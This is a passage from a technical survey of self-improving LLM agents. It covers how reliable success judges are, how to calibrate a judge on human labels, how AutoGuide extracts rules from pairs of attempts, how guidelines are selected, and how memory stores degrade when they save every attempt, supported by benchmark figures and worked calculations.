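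Newer judges tend to make the opposite error, rejecting attempts that succeeded. In November 2026, Subramanian tested four current judges on 292 of the AgentRewardBench attempts. Their precision ranged from 77% to 89%, but their recall was only 35% to 65%. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, was right about 89.3% of the attempts it accepted but recognised only 54.3% of the real successes. These results are only loosely comparable with those from 2025, because this test used fewer kinds of task and gave the judges no screenshots and only shortened page text. The missing evidence may have led the judges to reject some of the real successes.

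Part of the difference also comes from the choice of cut-off for counting an attempt as a success. Kev-4B, a small model in the same test, estimates each attempt's probability of success. With a cut-off of 50%, its precision was 65.3% and its recall 88.0%. Raising the cut-off until its precision matched that of GPT-5.6 with reasoning (about 82%) lowered its recall to 29.3%.

All four current judges detected loops well but side effects poorly. Their F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, were 84–90% for loops and 27–34% for side effects. The side-effect scores are rough because only 19 attempts had side effects.

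Better evidence can reduce false successes, meaning failed attempts that a judge labels as successful. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, describe a judge that works in stages:

1. It writes a checklist from the task alone, before seeing the attempt, so that it cannot fit the criteria to what the agent did.
2. For each criterion, it finds the most relevant screenshots in the whole attempt and scores the criterion against them. Where a screenshot contradicts the agent's account, the screenshot takes precedence.
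3. It looks separately for side effects that nobody asked for.
4. It decides whether a reasonable user would consider the task done.

On two sets of human-labelled attempts, this judge accepted only 1% and 8% of the failures, while an older judge from the WebVoyager benchmark, running on GPT-4o, accepted 45% and 60%. But the new judge still rejected almost a third of the real successes in both sets. Switching only the older judge's model, to the newer and stronger GPT-5.2, seems to have made that judge stricter more than it made it better. On the first set, the share of failures it accepted fell from 45% to 10%, but the share of successes it rejected rose from 24% to 44%.

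Human labels contain errors and disagreements too. Rosset and colleagues checked 30 attempts that AgentRewardBench's experts had labelled successful and judged 8 to be failures under their own guidelines. In another experiment, they showed annotators the new judge's reasoning, and the annotators changed 16.6% of their verdicts on success, nearly always from success to failure. The researchers attribute this to the judge finding failures that people had missed, though some annotators may have deferred to a confident explanation.

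Agreement about an attempt also depends on the question being asked. *EVIDENT* (2026) examines whether agents have evidence for what they report. Human annotators and judges rarely disagreed about whether a task was complete, but they disagreed more often about whether the evidence supported the agent's claims.

### Learning from labels that are often wrong

*ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents learn badly from judges that make this many mistakes. Its system stores short lessons from both successful and failed attempts. The system has no access to correct answers while it learns, so a judge built on the same model as the agent labels each attempt a success or a failure. On WebArena's 187 shopping tasks, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as both agent and judge, the judge labeled 72.7% of attempts correctly.

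That sounds tolerable, but its effect depends on how often the agent succeeds. Without stored lessons, the agent completed 39% of these tasks. Assume that the judge is equally likely to mislabel a success and a failure. Out of 1,000 attempts:

- Of 390 successes, it labels about 284 as successes and 106 as failures.
- Of 610 failures, it labels about 167 as successes and 443 as failures.

The judge therefore labels about 450 attempts as successes, but only 63% of them succeeded. Its failure labels are more reliable, with 81% correct. Success labels become less reliable when the agent succeeds less often. The same model completed 10.3% of the tasks that span several websites, and if the judge were just as accurate on those tasks, only 23% of the attempts it labelled as successes would have succeeded.

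The assumption of equal error rates matters a great deal, because judges with the same accuracy can make different kinds of mistakes. With 72.7% accuracy and a 39% success rate, the share of labelled successes that are real could range from 59%, if all the judge's mistakes were failures labelled as successes, to 100%, if they were all successes labelled as failures. In the second case, the judge would also miss 70% of the real successes.

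Ouyang and colleagues then varied the accuracy of the labels by flipping a chosen share of the true labels at random. The lowest accuracy they tested was 50%, which is no better than a coin toss. Perfect labels gave the best results, but success rates were similar between 70% and 90% accuracy, and the researchers conclude that the system is robust to noise in its labels.

This conclusion should be treated carefully because the experiment could easily miss a moderate effect. With 187 tasks, each measured success rate has a margin of error of about seven percentage points either way. More importantly, the experiment flipped labels at random, while real judges repeat the same kinds of mistake. Random errors are scattered over many different lessons, but a judge that always believes an agent's claim to have applied a filter would produce the same false lesson every time.

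How the labels are used also matters. The ReasoningBank agent has to discuss whether to use each lesson before it acts, so it can ignore a bad one. A model trained on attempts labelled successful can't ignore the mislabelled ones. Lù and colleagues point out that at 70% precision, 30% of its examples would be failed attempts.

### Good endings and poor routes

Even a correct verdict on the outcome leaves out how the agent got there. One agent may go straight to the right page, while another wanders in circles, tries buttons that don't work and succeeds on its last permitted step. Zhang and colleagues designed a score that separates the two. They call it the trajectory quality loss, and lower is better:

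loss = (1 − success) + (1 − process quality)

Success is 1 or 0. Process quality is e^(−penalties), where the penalties are the sum of four numbers between 0 and 1:

- Length: 0 for attempts of average length or shorter, rising to 1 for the longest attempt at the same task.
- Invalid actions: the share of actions that the environment did not accept.
- Loops: the share of actions that belong to an immediate repetition of the same action or sequence.
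- Early error: 1 − (step of the first error ÷ number of steps), or 0 if there was no error.

A program can compute all four from the log, without a judge model. Three invented attempts at one task show how the score behaves:

| Attempt | Outcome | Penalties | Process quality | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 steps without an error | Success | 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 20 steps, with 2 invalid and 4 repeated actions and the first error at step 5 | Success | 2.06 | 0.13 | 0.87 |
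| 10 steps, the last of them invalid | Failure | 0.10 | 0.90 | 1.10 |

Process quality is always above zero, so every success has a loss below 1 and every failure has a loss of at least 1. The formula can therefore rank attempts with the same outcome, but it never ranks a failure above a success.

During learning, Zhang and colleagues' system runs each task several times with stored lessons and several times without. The difference in loss between the two groups gives each lesson a score, which helps determine whether the agent sees it again. To test the score, the researchers replaced it with success or failure alone, in a version of the system that did not show the agent whole past trajectories. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's success rate fell from 91.4% to 78.8% on familiar ALFWorld tasks and from 89.8% to 79.4% on unseen ones. Qwen3.5-Flash's success rate fell from 88.1% to 76.9% on familiar tasks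 and from 86.3% to 82.3% on unseen ones.

DeepSeek-V4-Flash did worse with lesson values based on outcomes alone than with no values. When the system chose lessons only by their similarity to the task, the success rate recovered to 84.8% on familiar tasks and 83.1% on unseen ones. The researchers suggest that a strong model succeeds with most lessons, good or bad, so success is weak evidence of which lessons helped. Qwen3.5-Flash, which had a lower success rate to begin with, did slightly worse without the values.

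These effects are large, but they come from one text game in which loops and invalid actions are common. The score measures efficiency more than good judgment. An agent that quickly buys an unrequested warranty along with the shoes would incur no process penalty. One mistake can also count several times, because a repeated invalid command adds to all four penalties. A longer route is sometimes better, too. Expert human shoppers on WebShop visited an average of 11.3 pages per purchase, compared with 4.5 for the trained agent, and succeeded about twice as often.

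Outcome rewards measure what the user wants and leave the agent free to find a route nobody thought of. Their weakness, as in the banana-chip purchase, is credit assignment, because they don't show which steps led to the result. Process rewards can locate a mistake and identify what was useful in a failed attempt. Rosset and colleagues give the example of an agent that finds the right product and then reaches a login wall it has no password for. The agent gets the full process reward but no outcome reward, and a system trained only on outcomes might learn to avoid the correct steps.

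But step-by-step judging gives a judge more chances to be wrong. A judge that is right about 95% of individual steps, with independent errors, will mislabel at least one step in about half of all 14-step attempts. Judging steps is also harder than judging the outcome. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) has judges decide which subgoal each step of a computer task serves, whether that subgoal is feasible at that point and whether the step makes progress towards it, sometimes over hundreds of steps. It therefore seems sensible to judge success by the outcome, and to use process scores to choose between attempts that ended the same way.

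### Calibrating a judge on a human-labelled sample

Anyone who plans to learn from a judge's verdicts should first measure its errors on their own agent and tasks. A workable procedure is:

1. Write down what counts as success, including whether an unrequested side effect makes an attempt a failure.
2. Draw one random sample from the attempts that the judge accepted and another from those it rejected.
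3. Have at least two people label each attempt without seeing the judge's verdict. For recorded failures, they can use the four categories in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026): a genuine failure by the agent, a success that the checker wrongly rejected, a broken task, or unclear.
4. Report the share of accepted attempts that failed and the share of rejected attempts that succeeded, each with a margin of error.
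5. Use the judge's overall acceptance rate to work out how many real successes it loses.

*CUA-Universe* (2026), an environment for training computer-use agents, gives a good example of how to check a judge against human labels. Three annotators labelled 480 attempts the judge had accepted and 480 it had rejected, from 16 applications, without seeing its scores. Only 5 of the accepted attempts (1.0%) fell short of full success, and 25 of the rejected ones (5.2%) were full successes.

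Step 5 matters because 5.2% is the share of rejected attempts that had actually succeeded, and the share of all real successes that the judge rejects can be much larger. A judge with these error rates would reject about 11% of the real successes if it accepted 30% of all attempts, and about 32% if it accepted only 10%, perhaps because the tasks were harder.

Small samples leave a lot of uncertainty about how reliable a judge is. In *ANCHOR* (2026), a judge agreed with human annotators on 87 of 100 attempts, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 79.0% to 92.2% for the agreement rate. Error rates calculated separately for accepted and rejected attempts would have even wider intervals, because each would use only part of the sample.

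Planting errors in good attempts is an easier way to get labelled failures, but a judge should then be measured by how much more often it flags the faulty runs than the clean ones. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, planted faults in simulated customer-support conversations and showed a judge only the request and the final reply. Four kinds of fault left the reply unchanged, so the judge could not have detected them. It still flagged between 34% and 76% of the runs with these faults, and it flagged the matching clean runs just as often.

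Once the error rates are known, they can also correct a measured success rate. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of the failures that judges miss in customer transactions, points to a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

true success rate = (labelled success rate − f) ÷ (1 − f − m)

Here f is the share of failures that the judge labels as successes, and m is the share of successes that it labels as failures. In the shopping example, the judge labels 45% of attempts as successes, and f and m are both 27.3%, so the formula recovers the true rate of 39%. The formula corrects only the overall success rate, so mislabeled attempts stay mislabeled. It also assumes that f and m have not changed since the calibration, so a new agent or a new kind of task needs a new calibration sample.

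## Writing guidelines and choosing which to show

Once attempts have been judged, a model can compare good ones with bad ones and write rules describing what made the difference. AutoGuide (Fu et al., 2024) does this and stores each rule with a description of the state in which it applies. It shows the agent a rule only when the agent reaches the matching state. ExpeL, in contrast, puts its whole list of rules into every prompt.

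### From two attempts to a rule

AutoGuide writes its rules before the agent faces any test task. For each training task with one better and one worse attempt, it works as follows:

1. Take the two attempts, τ⁺ and τ⁻, where R(τ⁺) > R(τ⁻).
2. Find the step t at which their actions first differ.
3. Have a model read the part they share, up to the observation at step t, and describe the agent's state in one general sentence.
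4. Have a model compare this sentence with the states already on file. If one of them describes the same situation, reuse its wording. Otherwise, open a new entry.
5. Have a model read both attempts and the state description, explain why one attempt did better, and write a rule of the form "When in this state, if you want to do X, you should do Y".
6. File the rule under the state.

The result is a dictionary in which each state points to a list of rules.

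In one of the paper's examples, from WebArena's copy of Reddit, the two attempts differ from the first action, so their shared history is only the opening page. The model describes this state as "On the Reddit main page" and writes the rule that an agent looking for a specific forum should click the link "Forums", just above the link "Wiki". If another pair of attempts diverges on the same page for a different reason, step 4 files the new rule under the same state, even if the model initially describes the page in different words.

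The prompts define much of the method. The state description must be general enough to be the same for two customers with different requests on the same kind of page. The rule must leave out user names, forum names and the ID numbers of page elements, which change from visit to visit. It may recommend only actions that the better attempt took, which limits how much the model can invent.

The model doesn't always follow its instructions when writing rules. One published rule names the UpliftingNews forum, and another refers to a heading from the books forum. A rule for Google Flights has the agent type the destination into a box labelled "Where from?". A rule for Coursera has the agent click a course link twice, probably because the demonstration included two clicks.

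### Looking up rules during a task

At test time, AutoGuide repeats a short cycle before every action:

1. Describe the agent's current state, in the same way as during extraction.
2. Look for a matching state in the dictionary. If there is none, show no rules.
3. Fetch the rules stored under that state. If there are more than k, have a model pick the k most useful for the next action.
4. Add the state description and the chosen rules to the prompt, let the agent act, and start again.

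Fu and colleagues published enough rules to trace a whole task. Suppose a user asks the agent to post in a particular forum, and k is 2.

| State | Rules on file | Rule that fits | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the main page | Four: change a biography, find a forum, create a forum, vote on one user's posts | Find a forum | Click "Forums" |
| On the list of all forums | One: sort the list, then choose | The same | Click "Alphabetical", then the forum's name |
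| On a forum's main page | Two: find top posts, create a post | Create a post | Click "Submit" |
| On the form for a new post | One: what to do if the final button is out of sight | The same | Fill in the form, scroll down, click "Create submission" |

Only the main page needs a selection call, because it is the only state with more than two rules. The agent doesn't see the advice about biographies after it leaves that page. The method uses up to four model calls per step (describe, match, select, act), compared with one for ReAct.

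### The 2024 results

Fu and colleagues tested AutoGuide on held-out tasks in three environments.

| Test | Tasks | ReAct | ExpeL's rules | AutoGuide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 134 | 54.5% | 59.0% | 79.1% |
| WebShop | 100 | 30% | 35% | 46% |
| WebArena, Reddit tasks | 87 | 8.0% | 21.8% | 47.1% |

Adding Reflexion, with up to three trials per task, raised AutoGuide's scores to 88.1% on ALFWorld and 57% on WebShop. ReAct with the same retries reached 67.2% and 51%.

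The researchers also wrote 70 tasks for live websites and had people check the results. The agent's successes rose from 2 to 19 of 30 on GitHub with guidelines from three demonstrations, from 5 to 9 of 20 on Google Flights with guidelines from two, and from 1 to 14 of 20 on Coursera with guidelines from one. The gain on Coursera from a single demonstration is striking, though a small set of similar tasks on one site is the easiest case for this kind of learning.

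Rules also helped more than additional worked examples. With one example in its prompt, ReAct bought the right product on 30% of WebShop tasks. Six examples raised this to 38%, still below AutoGuide's 46%, and longer prompts often exceeded the model's context limit.

Newer agents have less room for such gains. In *RPMS* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 86.6% of ALFWorld games with ReAct and 98.5% with a method that combines retrieved rules with stored attempts.

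### What produced the gain?

Fu and colleagues attribute AutoGuide's lead over ExpeL to its selection of rules, because irrelevant ones can confuse an agent. In one ALFWorld attempt, the ExpeL agent followed a rule that didn't apply to its situation and went wrong. But the two agents also had different rules, learned from different attempts, because the researchers copied ExpeL's rules for ALFWorld and WebShop from the appendix of its paper. They also left out ExpeL's other component, the retrieval of similar past successes. Testing the effect of selection would require giving an agent all of AutoGuide's own rules at once, and no experiment in the paper does this.

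The paper does test other parts of the method on WebShop:

| Version | Success rate |
|---|---|
| ReAct | 30% |
| State descriptions, no rules | 36% |
| Rules, written and selected without state descriptions | 37% |
| Both | 46% |

Sentences such as "the agent is on a product's main page" (second row) contain no lesson from experience, yet they seem to have added six points, perhaps because they make the agent check where it is before acting. The rules themselves therefore added about ten of the sixteen points.

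With 100 tasks, each of these rates has a margin of error of nearly ten points either way. The full method probably beats ReAct, but its lead over either half alone could be partly luck. Luck could also explain some of the variation with the number of rules shown. Success was 30% with none, 42% with one, 46% with two, 47% with three and 43% with five. The researchers suggest that five rules make the agent overthink, but the four-task drop from three rules to five is too small to establish that.

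In the last of these tests, rules learned on WebShop raised the number of WebArena shopping tasks solved from 10 to 20 out of 98 (10.2% to 20.4%). The two shops look different, so GPT-4-turbo first adapted the rules to the new pages. Some of the benefit may have come from this extra step, which the ReAct agent did not have.

### Who learned from whom

AutoGuide's results are weaker evidence about agents that learn from their own attempts, because no agent on ALFWorld, WebShop or the Reddit tasks improved using only its own attempts and its own analysis of them. On ALFWorld and WebShop, the agent was GPT-3.5-turbo, but GPT-4-turbo wrote both the rules and, during training, the reflections that helped the agent turn failures into successes. On the Reddit tasks, GPT-4-turbo both acted and wrote the rules, but the better attempt in each pair was one of 19 human demonstrations.

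*JEF-Hinter* (Nekoei, Jaiswal and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-5-mini with hints it had written for itself. Its average reward rose from 0.61 to 0.68 on WorkArena-L1, a set of office tasks in the business software ServiceNow. On WebArena-Lite, a 165-task version of WebArena, it rose from 0.32 to 0.34, which is within the margin of error. Hints from the larger GPT-5 raised the reward on WorkArena-L1 by about another 0.05.

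*How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues, 2026) went further and used a single model, DeepSeek-V3.2, to attempt AppWorld's training tasks, write lessons from them and merge the lessons into 191 guidelines. With all the guidelines in its prompt, the model completed 89.3% of the 168 normal test tasks, up from 79.8%. So an agent can write guidelines that help it, at least when something else determines which attempts succeeded, as AppWorld's own checks did here.

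AutoGuide also needs to know which attempt in each pair earned a higher reward. In Ouyang and colleagues' shopping experiment, 39% of attempts succeeded, and the judge labelled 72.7% of attempts correctly. If such a judge mislabels successes and failures at the same rate, and the outcomes of two attempts are independent, then when we pair an attempt it calls a success with one it calls a failure, both labels would be right in only about 51% of pairs. In 42%, both attempts would have had the same outcome, so the model would be explaining a difference that doesn't exist. In the other 7%, both labels would be wrong, and the rule would recommend the mistake.

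### Tasks without a usable pair

A task that the agent always fails yields no pair, and neither does one that it always completes. If an agent succeeds with probability p and makes n independent attempts, the chance of at least one success and one failure is

P(pair) = 1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ

With five attempts, the chance of getting at least one success and one failure is 23% for a task the agent completes 5% of the time, 94% at a success rate of 50%, 41% at 90%, and 5% at 99%. Pairs are therefore scarce on very easy tasks, where the agent needs little advice, and on very hard ones, where advice would be most valuable.

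Agents often succeed on every attempt at a task or fail on every one, so fewer tasks produce both outcomes than one would expect from the average success rate. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026), an agent attempted 150 tasks eight times each and succeeded in 68% of its runs. It completed 77 tasks every time and 28 never, so only 45 tasks (30%) had both a success and a failure. If every task had been equally hard, about 95% would have had both.

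Nekoei and colleagues had the same problem when they rebuilt AutoGuide for newer models. AutoGuide produced hints from a GPT-5-mini agent's attempts for 28 of 125 tasks in MiniWoB++ (a set of small single-page web tasks), 21 of 33 in WorkArena-L1, and 26 of 165 in WebArena-Lite. The weaker GPT-5-nano supplied usable pairs for more tasks, 36 in MiniWoB++ and 31 in WorkArena-L1, perhaps because its results were more mixed.

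The JEF-Hinter system can write a hint from a single attempt, from two attempts with the same outcome, or from several attempts together, so it covers nearly every task. With a hint to use the "All" menu in the left panel instead of the global search, GPT-5-nano's success rate on one navigation task rose from 0 to 100%.

That hint, however, came from comparing a failure with a success. A model with only failures has to guess what would work. *Unified Context Evolution for LLM Agents* (2026) uses separate prompts for the different cases. The model has to hypothesize the right approach from the error messages when it has only failures, and it looks for choices that a naive agent would not have made when it has only successes.

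*Experiential Reflective Learning for Self-Improving LLM Agents* (2026) compared lessons from failures with lessons from successes on Gaia2, a benchmark for general assistants. Lessons from failures helped most on search tasks, where ruling out unproductive strategies raised the score by 14.3%. Lessons from successes helped most on execution tasks, where repeating sequences that had worked raised it by 9.0%. The value of studying failures may therefore depend on the kind of task.

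### Is the first difference the decisive one?

AutoGuide assumes that the first step where two attempts differ explains their different results. That is reasonable when a single wrong click makes an attempt fail. But two attempts to buy banana chips might first differ in the wording of a search, with little effect, and one might fail later because the agent didn't choose a flavour. The model would identify the mistake from reading both attempts, but AutoGuide would still store the rule for use on the search page, where it doesn't help.

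*XRepoSkill* (2026), which extracts rules for software tasks, makes this objection directly. It still examines the first difference, but also what the failed attempt lacked compared with the successful solution.

JEF-Hinter has a model choose one or two decisive steps from anywhere in an attempt. It then gives the hint writer the full sequence of actions and reasoning, but page contents only around those steps, which cuts the input by 80–95%. With GPT-5 as both agent and hint writer, average reward on WorkArena-L1 was 0.661 without hints, 0.715 with hints from one complete attempt, and 0.770 with hints from the decisive steps of two attempts. The last version also had a second attempt to compare, so its advantage may not come entirely from focusing on the decisive steps.

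Finding the decisive step is hard even for people. In *Executable Prefix Values*, researchers gave judges 47 failed attempts and 10 others as decoys, and asked which step contained the mistake. The two judge models whose answers were most similar, GPT-5.5 and o3, marked the same step in only 21 of the 57. Two human annotators agreed on the exact step in 15 of 30 failures. A program is a crude tool for this, but it can reliably find the first difference.

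### Learning from recoveries and inefficient successes

An attempt can contain a lesson even if it has no partner with a different outcome. Fang, Isahagian and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory-Informed Memory Generation for Self-Improving Agent Systems*, extract three kinds of tip, which they illustrate with online shopping:

- A strategy tip comes from a clean success. Before starting checkout, the agent should confirm that the cart has items and that the address and payment method are set.
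- A recovery tip comes from an error that the agent repaired. If checkout fails because there is no payment method, add one before retrying.
- An optimization tip comes from a success that took too long. To empty a cart, use the single command that clears it, instead of removing items one by one.

AutoGuide could learn from a repaired error or a slow success only if another attempt at the same task had scored differently.

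The system first sorts the agent's written reasoning into analysis, planning, checking and reflection, and classifies the outcome. If no external verdict is available, it infers one from the agent's own remarks, which carries the risks of letting an agent grade itself. A model then works backwards from each error, recovery or inefficiency. For an error, it separates the immediate cause from the decision that led to it, which may have come many steps earlier. Finally, it writes the tips.

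The system can write tips for a whole attempt or for one subtask at a time. Finding a Spotify artist and moving a phone alarm have little in common, but both involve logging in and reading through several pages of results. If the system writes two to four tips for each subtask, it can apply a lesson about logging in to one app when it uses another.

Fang and colleagues tested the system on AppWorld, using GPT-4.1 to attempt the tasks and write the tips. AppWorld groups variants of a task, usually three, into a scenario, and an agent completes a scenario only if it completes every variant.

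| Tips written for | How the system chose them | Tasks completed | Scenarios completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tips | – | 69.6% | 50.0% |
| Subtasks | A model chose | 73.2% | 64.3% |
| Subtasks | Similarity of at least 0.6 | 73.8% | 57.1% |
| Whole attempts | Similarity of at least 0.6 | 72.0% | 62.5% |
| Whole attempts | Similarity of at least 0.5 | 70.2% | 57.1% |
| Whole attempts | At least 0.5, three closest matches only | 66.7% | 48.2% |

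Similarity here is computed from numerical representations of the task descriptions. The last row shows that a bad selection rule can make an agent perform worse than it would with no tips.

The gain in tasks is small, from 69.6% to 73.2%, or six more tasks out of 168. Jayaram and colleagues, who include most of the same researchers, later found that about 32 of these tasks changed outcome between identical runs of DeepSeek-V3.2, and they treat differences under about five tasks as noise. The gain in scenarios is more convincing, at eight out of 56. Six of the eight were hard scenarios, of which the agent completed 4 of 21 without tips and 10 with them. A later test found a smaller gain in tasks. With GPT-4.1 in CUGA, IBM's multi-agent assistant, guidelines from a newer version of the system raised task completion only from 71.0% to 72.4%, averaged over three trials.

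The experiments also don't show that recoveries and inefficient successes contributed to the gain, because Fang and colleagues did not test the system with one kind of tip removed. Learning from them is still a sensible idea.

### Some of the rules or all of them

Jayaram and colleagues had each model write its own guidelines and then work on AppWorld with either all of them or a subset, a comparison missing from the AutoGuide paper.

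| Model | No guidelines | Subset | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 39.9% | 55.4% (about 29) | 51.2% (199) |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 79.8% | 85.7% (47) | 89.3% (191) |
| GLM-5.3-Flash, in CUGA | 87.8% | 88.4% (29) | 93.2% (164) |

The weakest model, gpt-oss-120b, did best with a selection of guidelines, while the two stronger models did best with all of them. DeepSeek-V3.2's success rose with each increase in the number of guidelines, from 0 to 12, 19, 47 and 191. Of the 191, 144 each came from a single lesson. The agent seems to have benefited from these, though a person editing the list would probably delete many as too narrow. The subset's seven-task advantage for gpt-oss-120b is less certain, because the researchers chose the best of four settings on the same test tasks.

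This pattern makes AutoGuide's explanation plausible for GPT-3.5, which too many rules may well have confused. Current agents don't necessarily need the same protection. When Jayaram and colleagues gave AppWorld's standard agent every guideline, success didn't fall for any of the five models they tested this way, although GLM-5 gained nothing and Gemma-4-31B gained only 1.2 points.

ExpeL's results with newer models are just as uneven. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) compared ExpeL with ReAct on several open models. On ALFWorld, success with ExpeL fell from 29.3% to 7.2% for Llama-4-Scout but rose from 72.7% to 96.7% for Gemma-4-31B. On WebShop, Gemma-4-31B also did worse with ExpeL, falling from 43.3% to 38.6%. Because a full list of guidelines can help a model in one environment and hurt it in another, anyone deploying an agent should test lists of several lengths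 on their own tasks.

When accuracy doesn't settle which guidelines to show, the choice may depend on compute. Showing all 191 guidelines raised DeepSeek-V3.2's token use per task by 78%, because the harness resends them at every step. Showing a set of 47 raised it by 27%. AutoGuide keeps the prompt short but makes extra model calls. JEF-Hinter is a compromise that uses less compute. It retrieves a few hints once, based on the user's goal, and the agent chooses among them as it works.

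Choosing guidelines only at the start of a task can miss those whose conditions become true later. For example, an agent can't know at the start that checkout will fail for lack of a payment method. *Decision Context* (2026) therefore recommends searching for rules again between tool calls, as new data comes in. It also warns that similarity search misses formatting rules. An instruction to include "USD" with amounts of money looks nothing like the requests it applies to, so it needs its own label. *Sentry* (2026) goes further and shows lessons from past failures only when it diagnoses a failure in progress.

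### What makes a rule usable

A usable rule starts with a condition that the agent can check. "When checkout fails with a 'payment method required' error" refers to text on the screen, whereas "when the situation is unclear" leaves the agent to guess. Exceptions matter too. For each rule, *Remembering Is Not Enough* (2026) stores two lists of conditions the agent can observe, one for when to use the rule and one for when to avoid it.

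The condition also has to be broad enough to apply again. In one example on IBM's business platform watsonx Orchestrate, an agent tried to submit an expense claim with a HEIC image as the receipt, and had to convert the file and resubmit. The resulting guideline was to convert receipts in unsupported formats before submitting them. When a later claim came with a TIFF receipt, the agent converted it first and submitted once. A guideline that mentioned only HEIC files might not have helped with the TIFF.

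The action should be specific enough to carry out but general enough to reuse. Nekoei and colleagues give their hint writer examples of bad advice. "Click the button with ID [123]" is too specific, because the number will change, and a reminder to pay careful attention to detail is too vague. Wording also matters, since according to *Decision Context*, agents follow instructions more consistently than they follow descriptions of past corrections.

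A guideline that specifies a clear action can still be wrong. One of DeepSeek-V3.2's guidelines, derived from many of its own attempts, was to keep requesting pages of results until one contained fewer items than the page limit. The agent assumed a limit of 20, but the default was 5, so it mistook the first full page for the last and missed everything after it. It had completed the same task without guidelines. Jayaram and colleagues rewrote the rule by hand so that the agent sets the page limit itself and continues until a page comes back empty, which removes the need to assume a limit. Success on hard tasks rose from 66.7% to 73.0%.

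To find a mistake like this, a reviewer needs to see where the rule came from. Fang and colleagues store the source attempt's ID and outcome with each tip. A reviewer can then check whether the attempt supports the rule, and withdraw the rule if the attempt turns out to have been mislabelled. But in an early version of IBM's system, the step that merged similar lessons silently discarded some information about their origins, including the number of lessons behind each guideline. The system now counts the source lessons before and after every merge, and an automated test checks that the totals agree.

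## Keeping a store of lessons as attempts accumulate

AutoGuide writes its rules from a fixed set of practice attempts, so a bad rule can spoil a later task but can't lead to more bad rules. An agent that goes on learning while it works doesn't have this protection. Its store of lessons affects its next attempt, and the next lesson comes from that attempt. If mₜ is the store when the agent starts task t, then

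τₜ depends on mₜ, and mₜ₊₁ = update(mₜ, τₜ)

Suppose a shopping agent buys a snack without choosing a flavour, and a lenient judge accepts the purchase. The agent saves the attempt as an example of success. When the next customer wants something similar, the agent retrieves this example, skips the flavour again and saves a second example with the same mistake.

### Agents copy what they retrieve

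Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, measured this effect in three agents built on GPT-4o-mini. One writes code to answer questions about hospital records, one plans a car's path, and one identifies attacks from network traffic. Before each task, the agent retrieves the one to four most similar past tasks and what it did in each. The more closely a retrieved task resembled the current one, the more closely the agent's output resembled the stored output. The researchers call this experience-following, and they also found it with GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.

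Copying helps only if the store contains good work. Xiong and colleagues compared four policies for saving attempts, each starting from the same 100 or 180 examples:

| What the agent saves | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every attempt | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Attempts that a model judge accepts | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
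| Attempts that match the correct answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Saving everything was worse than saving nothing on the first two tasks. The model judge was good enough to help with hospital records, but on the driving task the agent would have done better with only its original 180 examples.

The researchers checked whether errors in the records were to blame by rerunning the driving tasks with the same retrieved examples, but with correct paths in place of the agent's stored ones. When the agent saved every attempt, the performance gap between the two versions kept growing. With the strictest filter, the gap closed, and after about 2,000 tasks the agent did better with its own stored attempts than with the correct paths.

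A small calculation shows how such a loop settles. Suppose an agent succeeds 50% of the time after retrieving a correct example and 20% of the time after retrieving a wrong one. If it saves every attempt, the share of correct examples in the store, q, drifts towards the agent's own success rate:

q = 0.5q + 0.2(1 − q), so q ≈ 0.29

Without a filter, an agent that started with a perfect store and a 50% success rate would end up at 29%. A perfect filter would keep it at 50%. If the filter relied on a judge that mislabels 27.3% of successes and 27.3% of failures, as in the earlier estimate for ReasoningBank, the agent would settle at about 39%. So even a mediocre filter prevents about half of the loss, if its mistakes are random.

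### Saving successes as they happened

In *Self-Generated In-Context Examples Improve LLM Agents for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Sarukkai, Xie and Fatahalian (2025) built a simple store of raw experience. Their agent, based on GPT-4o-mini, starts with 4 to 18 human-written examples and works through a set of training tasks. At each step, it retrieves the stored passages most similar to its current situation. If the environment reports success, the agent adds the whole attempt to the store. It discards failed attempts because it has no way to identify which of their steps were good.

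The researchers then tested the agent on other tasks in ALFWorld, InterCode-SQL (writing database queries) and Wordcraft (combining elements to make new ones):

| Store | ALFWorld | InterCode-SQL | Wordcraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written examples only | 73% | 75% | 55% |
| With all the agent's own successes | 89% | 79% | 64% |
| With the best of several stores copied | 91% | 78% | 64% |
| With the best example for each task | 90% | 81% | 72% |
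| With both kinds of curation | 93% | 82% | 69% |

Learning from its own successes helps the agent about as much as letting the original agent try each task two or three times and counting its best result. On ALFWorld, it also matches upgrading the model to GPT-4o, which scored 88% with only the human-written examples. Most of the benefit comes early. The agent reached 84% on ALFWorld after 100 training tasks and needed another 3,400 to reach 89%.

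Identical training runs produced stores of noticeably different quality, because an early chance success influences many later attempts. Sarukkai and colleagues used this variation to curate the store. They grew five copies separately and, after 10, 20, 40 tasks and so on, replaced the worst-performing one with a duplicate of the best.

Their second method scores each stored attempt by what happened when the agent used it:

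Q(τ) = retrievals of τ during successful tasks ÷ all retrievals of τ

If the agent retrieved an attempt five times during tasks it completed and five times during tasks it failed, that attempt would have a Q of 0.5. For each training task, the final store keeps only the successful attempt with the highest Q. This can remove lucky successes, in which the agent made a bad decision that happened not to matter. These attempts are correctly labeled as successes but cause failures when the agent copies them.

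Q measures association, so an attempt that the agent retrieves mainly on hard tasks will look bad even if it helps. An attempt also shares credit with whatever else the agent retrieved with it. Q still seems to have been useful on Wordcraft, where success rose from 64% to 72%. The gains on the other two benchmarks are closer in size to the variation between runs, and both methods need five times as many model calls during training.

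### ReasoningBank: distil and append

Raw attempts are long, and they tie a lesson to the details of one task. ReasoningBank stores condensed experience instead, and it learns on the test tasks themselves. For each new task, the system goes through five steps:

1. Retrieve the lessons from the most similar past tasks and add them to the agent's instructions.
2. Attempt the task.
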